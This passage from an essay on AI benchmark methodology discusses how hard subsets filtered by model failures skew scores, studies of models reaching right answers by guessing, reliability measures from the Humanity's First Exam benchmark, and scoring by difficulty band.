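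The effect is smaller when most instances are far beyond the model. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* describes two runs of GPT-5 Pro on 48 problems from the original, uncorrected version. The model solved six problems in each run and eight in total, so it solved four of them both times. It would have scored about 5% in the second run on a hard subset made up of the 42 problems it failed in the first. The two runs used different software, so even this small change may not be due to chance alone.

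Keeping only instances that a model fails several times reduces chance failures but can raise the share of wrong keys, because a model also tends to fail repeatedly when the key is wrong. In the example at the start of this section, suppose that the model has a 92% chance of solving each sound instance on each attempt. It will fail only about 6 of the 970 twice in a row, along with all 30 faulty ones, so 83% of the subset will have wrong keys. If it instead always fails the same 78 sound instances, the share stays at 28%. Guo's strictest filter left the highest share of wrong labels and almost no chance failures. When the classifiers saw new random crops of the surviving images, they gave the original label only 0.7% of the time.

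### Right answers by invalid routes

A model can also get credit on a hard subset for problems it can't solve properly, by guessing an answer and checking that it looks right. Ren, Zhai and colleagues (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Method*, studied how often this happens in mathematics, physics and chemistry. They count a solution as a shortcut if it uses guessing, searching or an unsupported assertion in place of the step the problem was meant to test. In one case, a model had to find a general formula for a sequence. It worked out the first few terms, found that they fitted a formula based on the golden ratio, and gave that formula as its answer without proving it.

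The researchers collected 3,528 solutions by 11 models to competition problems and questions from Humanity's Last Exam, and added 603 solutions to easy textbook problems for comparison. A panel of three language models judged each solution by majority vote, without seeing the reference answer. No model judged its own work, so when a panel member had written the solution, the other two judges had to agree. To test the panel, 21 experts with doctorates labelled 300 solutions between them.

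The panel flagged 2.2% of solutions to the easy problems, 28.3% to the competition problems and 37.4% to the questions from Humanity's Last Exam. When only the strongest model from each family is counted, the figures are 2.2%, 16.1% and 26.3%. These percentages are shares of all solutions, including those with wrong answers. The panel flagged 60.4% of GPT-4.1's solutions, but only 10.1% of the model's answers were right, so most of its shortcuts led to wrong answers.

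The shortcuts that matter for benchmark scores are those that reached the right answer. The table gives results, in per cent, for six of the models on the competition and Humanity's Last Exam problems combined.

| Model | Right answers | Right and not flagged | Share of right answers flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 48.1 | 38.0 | 21.0 |
| Kimi K3 | 46.9 | 41.7 | 11.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 44.0 | 40.4 | 8.2 |
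| Claude Opus 4.7 | 42.0 | 33.1 | 21.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 34.0 | 26.0 | 23.7 |
| GPT-4.1 | 10.1 | 5.7 | 44.1 |

Averaged over all 11 models, about 19% of the right answers came from flagged solutions. On the easy problems the share was at most about 2.5%, since the panel flagged 2.2% of solutions and 89.1% of the answers were right. Right answers are therefore weaker evidence of the intended reasoning on the harder problems, which a hard subset keeps. Leaving out the flagged solutions also drops GPT-5.5 from first place to third.

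Ren and colleagues describe their figures as lower bounds because the panel missed 39% of the shortcuts that experts identified. But the panel also flagged 17% of the solutions that experts considered sound. With those error rates, it would overstate the number of shortcuts whenever the true share was below about 30%, and most of the shares in the last column are below that. The error rates evidently vary, since the panel flagged so few solutions to easy problems. The true shares could be higher or lower than the table suggests. Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7 also benefited from being on the panel, because flagging their solutions required a unanimous vote.

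Some of the flagged methods are also defensible. One problem asks which six consecutive primes multiply to a given 32-digit number. A model took the number's sixth root and tried nearby primes until their product matched. The researchers treat this as a shortcut, but a matching product proves that the answer is right, because a whole number has only one factorisation into primes. Many mathematicians would solve the problem the same way.

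Difficulty may not fully explain the rise either. The panel flagged 16% of solutions on PHYBench, a set of hard physics problems, and 42% on the mathematics questions from Humanity's Last Exam. Ren and colleagues suggest that the form of the answer matters, because a whole number is easier to guess and check than a formula. A designer who selects hard questions with short, easily graded answers may be making this kind of guessing easier.

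### Remedies and their costs

Using several filter models from different developers makes the subset less unfair to any one of them. Phang and colleagues suggest this, but point out that it takes more compute and does nothing about ambiguous instances, which every filter model they tried tended to select. Guo's results show that requiring all the filter models to fail an instance also makes wrong answer keys more common. Requiring most of them to fail would be a compromise.

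Scoring only held-out models, which took no part in the filtering, removes the most direct bias. But designers usually filter with the best models available, which are the ones readers most want to compare. Held-out models can also be closely related to a filter model and share its weaknesses. If a filter model must appear in the results, it should at least be run again, since its score on the run used for filtering is zero by construction. The new score will still be biased, but it will show how many of the original failures were due to chance.

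Checking the keys after filtering is the most valuable precaution, but it also takes the most work. In the opening example, the designer would have to review only 108 instances instead of 1,000, but those instances need the most expertise. OpenAI had at least six software engineers review each of 138 problems from SWE-bench Verified. Ansari and colleagues, even with dozens of physicists, could review only 56 of the 70 questions in one benchmark. AI systems now do part of this work. They helped audit FrontierMath and SWE-Bench Pro, but human reviewers found more faults than the automated check in both cases.

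Reviewers also have to look for wrong answer keys. Ren and colleagues had experts label solutions, many of them to questions from Humanity's Last Exam. The experts noticed faults in only about 3% of the problems, but their task was to judge the solutions.

A hard subset can still be hard after such a check, though it may become much smaller. Guo took 5,735 images that at least 50 of the 66 classifiers got wrong and kept the 444 for which both relabellings listed the labelled object and nothing else. The accuracy of 36 held-out classifiers rose from 22% to 44%, so they still got more than half of the remaining images wrong.

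Checking answer keys does not stop models from guessing. To reduce guessing, Ren and colleagues added instructions that discouraged shortcuts and let the model decline to answer. The strictest version, which made models plan their derivation, cut the share of flagged solutions from 22.3% to 6.9%. It also cut the share of answers that were right and not flagged from 34.7% to 31.3%, because models gave up on some problems they could have solved. A milder version, which explained how the solution would be graded, reduced flagged solutions to 12.6% without lowering the share of right, unflagged answers. Both versions add work to the evaluation, because someone has to judge the solutions as well as the answers.

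Reporting the score on the full benchmark beside the score on the hard subset takes almost no extra work. It corrects none of these faults, but it limits the harm, because the full benchmark has a smaller share of wrong keys and was not selected from the filter model's failures. With both scores and the size of the subset, readers can also work out how a model did on the instances that the filter removed. Suppose a new model gets 90% on the 1,000 instances in the opening example and 40% on the 108 in the hard subset. It must have solved about 857 of the 892 easier ones, or 96%, and failed about 35 that the filter model had solved.

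## What easy instances still measure

The new model's score on the hard subset does not reflect those 35 or so failures. Whether they matter depends on what the score is used for.

People use benchmark scores to judge at least three things: the hardest task a model can do, how often it succeeds on ordinary work, and how dependably it repeats a success. A mathematician looking for a proof mostly cares about the first. If a model finds a proof once in 50 attempts and a program can check it, the other 49 attempts cost only money. A company that has a model read 10,000 invoices cares about ordinary work, where 99% accuracy leaves 100 invoices wrong. The remedy depends on whether the model repeats the same errors. If it always misreads handwritten invoices, staff can take those over. If it misreads a different 1% each time, staff can't tell in advance which ones to check, but running the model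 several times and comparing the answers would catch most of the errors.

A hard subset measures only what a model can do at its limit, and evaluators have focused on that limit. The current index in Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking* includes a hard subset of a science benchmark called CritPt, and the page lists GPQA Diamond, MMLU-Pro and MATH-500 as legacy evaluations. This makes sense for ranking the best models, but most ordinary work is not at the limit. In the Wikidata graph that Rameshkumar and colleagues measured, for example, only about 1% of node pairs needed a search as deep as those on which the models' performance collapsed.

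### Humanity's First Exam

In November 2026, Google DeepMind released *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark that measures dependability on easy tasks. Its name plays on Humanity's Last Exam. The 544 prompts test 20 basic skills, such as counting, simple arithmetic and following a formatting rule. One prompt asks how many coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. Another asks for the colour of the third letter of each word on a neon sign.

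The prompts form 136 families of four. Each family has a seed question and three variations that change the wording, objects or layout but keep the logic, according to Faisal (2026), in *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*. The benchmark has several measures:

- pass@1 is the share of prompts that a model gets right on a single attempt.
- pass@4 is the share that it gets right at least once in four attempts.
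- pass^4 is the share that it gets right on all four attempts.
- Family pass^4 is the share of families in which it gets all four prompts right on all four attempts, which takes 16 right answers.

Family pass@4 gives credit for solving a family at least once. The top five of the 18 models scored 96% to 98% on single attempts and 100% on family pass@4, but averaged 85.8% on family pass^4. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra did best, with 97.8% on single attempts and 92.4% on family pass^4. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 73.7% on family pass^4, and the weakest model 18.6%.

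Small error rates add up over repeated attempts. If a model has a 97% chance of answering a prompt correctly and the attempts are independent, its chance of four right answers in a row is 0.97⁴, or about 89%. For 16 in a row it is 0.97¹⁶, or about 61%. The top models did much better than that, so their errors must be concentrated in certain prompts or families. The table shows three imaginary models that all score 97% on single attempts.

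| Where the errors fall | pass^4 | Family pass^4 |
|---|---|---|
| Every attempt at every prompt has a 3% chance of error | 89% | 61% |
| The model always fails the same 3% of prompts, each in a different family | 97% | 88% |
| The model always fails the same 3% of prompts, which make up whole families | 97% | 97% |

The top models average 85.8%, close to the 88% that a model would score if it answered a repeated prompt the same way every time but always failed one prompt in some of the families. A low family score can therefore come from sensitivity to small variations as well as from inconsistency between attempts. Comparing it with pass^4 for single prompts helps to tell the two apart. If errors were random, a user could remove nearly all of them by asking five times and taking the most common answer. This helps much less if the model keeps failing the same prompts.

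The results also show that saturation depends on the measure. For 12 of the models, family pass@4 was between 98.5% and 100%, so the benchmark was saturated by that measure when it was released. Family pass^4 for the same models ranged from 18.6% to 92.4%, so easy instances can separate models well if the evaluator counts repeated successes.

*Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability* (Rojas, 2026) reports that failures of visual perception made up 73% of the wrong answers. These included misjudging a position, direction or path in an image (31% of wrong answers) and miscounting objects (23%). Only 316 of the 544 prompts include an image, so the error rate on those must have been at least about twice the rate on text prompts. Extra reasoning also helped far less with images than with text. A model used only for text should therefore be more reliable than the overall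 figures suggest.

### The choice of prompts

The prompts in Humanity's First Exam are not a random sample of easy questions. Kelly and colleagues tried each seed question four times on each of five models, including Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, and kept it only if at least one attempt failed. Reviewers also had to find the task easy to explain and solvable without expertise, and a frontier model's failure had to seem absurd, a criterion the researchers call "Shock Value".

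So the benchmark is a subset selected for model failures, like Humanity's Last Exam, though its filter is much looser. Five models with four attempts each have 20 chances to fail. If each attempt has a 3% chance of error, a question passes the filter 46% of the time. If the chance is 0.1%, it passes only 2% of the time. The filter therefore strongly favours questions that models sometimes get wrong over the many simple questions that they almost never get wrong. The scores are good evidence that the best models still fail some elementary tasks, and they can be used to compare how often models do so. But they don't measure how often models fail on easy questions in general, which is probably much less.

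Rojas reports that a public contest, open until December 15, offers prizes for everyday questions that current models still get wrong. If DeepMind adds the winning questions to future versions of the benchmark, scores could fall without any model getting worse.

People get some of these questions wrong too. According to Faisal, at least three of four human raters answered every seed question correctly, and the raters averaged 90.8% on a single attempt, below the best models' 96% to 98%. If the average covers exactly those ratings, about 37% of the seed questions had one wrong answer among the four raters. People also make mistakes on tasks they find easy. In *Children's Intelligence Tests Pose Challenges for MLLMs?* (2026), participants aged 20 to 25 scored between 93% and 100% on simple puzzles, and some attributed their errors to clicking in the wrong place. It would be interesting to know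 how many people could give 16 right answers in a row.

### Solving a harder problem and failing an easier one

Dropping easy instances would lose little information if a model that solves hard problems could be trusted to solve easier ones. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Can Large Language Models Always Solve Easy Problems*, tested whether it can, using 732 pairs of questions in mathematics, programming and instruction-following. The hard question in each pair requires everything the easy one does, and more. In one pair, John has two houses with three bedrooms each, and the easy question asks for the number of bedrooms. The hard question adds that each bedroom has two windows and asks for the number of windows.

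The researchers estimated a model's chance of solving each question by sampling several answers. They then calculated a consistency score:

consistency score = Σ(eᵢ × hᵢ) / Σhᵢ

Here eᵢ and hᵢ are the model's chances of solving the easy and the hard question in pair i. The score is the probability that the model solves the easy question in a pair, given that it solved the hard one.

GPT-4 Turbo had the highest average, 92.2%, with 96.8% in mathematics and 88.1% in programming. It solved 85.5% of all the easy programming questions, so its success rate on them was less than 3 points higher when it had solved the harder version. The difference was much larger for a weak model. Llama 2 70B solved 34.5% of the easy programming questions overall, but 74.7% when it had solved the harder version.

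Ordinary slips can produce a consistency score below 100%. A model with a 92% chance of solving every question, easy or hard, would score 92% even though no easy question was harder for it than its partner. Yang and colleagues did trace some of GPT-4's failures on easy questions to particular causes, such as redundant information in the question. A hard subset would have missed both kinds of failure.

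These models are long out of date, and Humanity's First Exam is better evidence about current ones. Even GPT-6.2 Astra got at least one instance wrong in 7.6% of the exam's families.

### Benchmarks with cleaned answer keys

Errors in an answer key make a small failure rate hard to measure. When models score 95% on an easy benchmark, people tend to attribute the other 5% to errors in the benchmark. In *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?*, researchers at MIT tested that assumption on 15 benchmarks that models had largely mastered. They gave each question to several models, inspected by hand every question that at least one model got wrong, then corrected wrong answers in the key and removed faulty questions.

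The assumption was partly right. About 5% of the GSM8K questions had errors, and on most of the 15 benchmarks, more than half of the models' apparent failures came from faults in the benchmark. But on most of the cleaned sets, still no model got everything right. In one question, stirring coffee with a pen was a bad idea "because it got full of ink", and most of the models, including o3-mini, failed to work out that "it" was the coffee. Several models made a more systematic error. When asked which of two events came second, they named the first more than 85% of the time.

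The researchers did not inspect questions where every model's answer matched the answer key, so the cleaned sets may still contain some wrong keys. This does little harm when the sets are used to find real failures, because a person has checked every question that any of those models failed.

The researchers also explain why such failures last. Developers usually retire a benchmark once scores reach 90% to 95%, so they have little reason to work on the remaining failures. The researchers distinguish a model's capabilities frontier, the most advanced tasks it can do, from its reliability frontier, the most advanced tasks it can do consistently without error. To locate the reliability frontier in mathematics, they used six cleaned sets, from one-step sums to high-school problems, and looked for the hardest set on which a model scores 100%. This standard is demanding, but the sets are small.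 A model with a true error rate of 3% has about a 5% chance of a perfect score on 100 questions.

### The evidence needed for 99% reliability

According to a note METR published in January 2026, measuring a 99% time horizon instead of its usual 50% one would take about 300 highly diverse tasks in each band of task length.

The note does not derive the figure of 300, but a simple calculation gives the same number. A model with a true success rate of 99% would pass 300 independent tasks in a row only about 5% of the time, so a perfect run is good evidence that the true rate is above 99%. The tasks have to be diverse because 300 similar ones might not include the kind of task the model would fail in actual use.

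The suite would also need far less than 1% label noise (broken or unfair tasks and wrong answer keys). If 2% of the tasks were impossible to pass, no model could score above 98%, and every model's estimated 99% horizon would be zero.

Evaluators also cannot infer high reliability directly from the 50% horizon. With METR's formula and a slope of 1, a model with a 50% horizon of 16 hours would have a 99% horizon of about 10 minutes, but this assumes the curve keeps the same shape at high success rates. METR's curve has only two parameters and does not fit its top and bottom separately, so doing better on very long tasks can even lower a model's estimated 80% horizon. Yet METR points out that some tasks are worth automating only at success rates of 98% or more, because errors are costly or hard to spot.

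The horizon also depends heavily on the kind of work. METR found horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for using a computer visually than for software and research tasks, partly because of poor perception. This fits the results of Humanity's First Exam, and it means that we can infer little about a model's reliability on easy visual tasks from its reliability on easy programming tasks.

### Reliable success by a trivial strategy

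Supporters of hard subsets can reasonably reply that success on easy instances must come from an ability to show that the ability is reliable. A greedy rule and an agent that does nothing will both pass certain instances every time, but neither has the ability that the benchmark is meant to test.

This may not matter for ordinary work that stays the same, but if the work changes, a strategy that has succeeded many times can fail without warning.

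Variations like those in Humanity's First Exam are a partial answer. A model that guesses there are four mugs without steam may be right once, but it is unlikely to guess correctly on four different pictures with four attempts each. However, the variations must include cases where the shortcut fails. The value-per-kilogram rule in the earlier example packs the knapsack perfectly at capacities of 11, 12, 13 and 14 kg, so it would get full marks on a family made of those four variations, but not on one that included 10 kg. Evaluators should therefore run the shortcut on the whole family and, if it passes, change the family before drawing any conclusion about reliability.

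The reply does not apply to failures, since a model that often miscounts mugs is unreliable at counting them, whatever its method.

### Scores by difficulty band

One set of results can address all three questions if the evaluator divides the instances into difficulty bands and reports each band separately. The results for each band should include the number of instances, the score of the best trivial strategy, the share of instances the model gets right on a single attempt, and the share it gets right on every one of several attempts.

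The bands should be set independently of which instances models solve. An easy band is meant largely to reveal surprising failures, and it could hardly contain any if it were made up of instances that models get right. Human judgements of difficulty are a better basis here, even though people and models differ in what they find hard. For example, ReliabilityBench, a dataset from 2024, uses such judgements. According to *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales* (2026), people first judged the difficulty of questions in subjects such as simple arithmetic and geography, and the researchers then tested language models on the same questions. The dataset has 401 questions, each in 27 wordings, and also records how often people got them right.

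The easy band should usually be the largest, because measuring a small error rate takes many instances. It also needs the most accurate answer keys. The table gives invented results, in per cent, for two models on 1,000 packing problems.

| Band | Instances | Greedy baseline | Model A, one attempt | Model A, all of four | Model B, one attempt | Model B, all of four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
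| Easy | 600 | 90 | 99 | 97 | 92 | 75 |
| Medium | 300 | 30 | 80 | 60 | 84 | 62 |
| Hard | 100 | 0 | 20 | 5 | 50 | 30 |

Both models score 85.4% on the whole set. B looks far better on the hard band, and it is the right choice for a difficult problem if somebody can check the answer. But B's 92% on the easy band is barely above the greedy baseline, and it shows only that B solved at least 20% of the easy instances on which the greedy rule fails. A's 99% shows that A solved at least 90% of those instances.

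Readers can also weight the bands to match their own work. If 95% of a company's packing problems are easy, 4% are medium and 1% are hard, it can expect A to solve about 97% of them on a single attempt and B about 91%.
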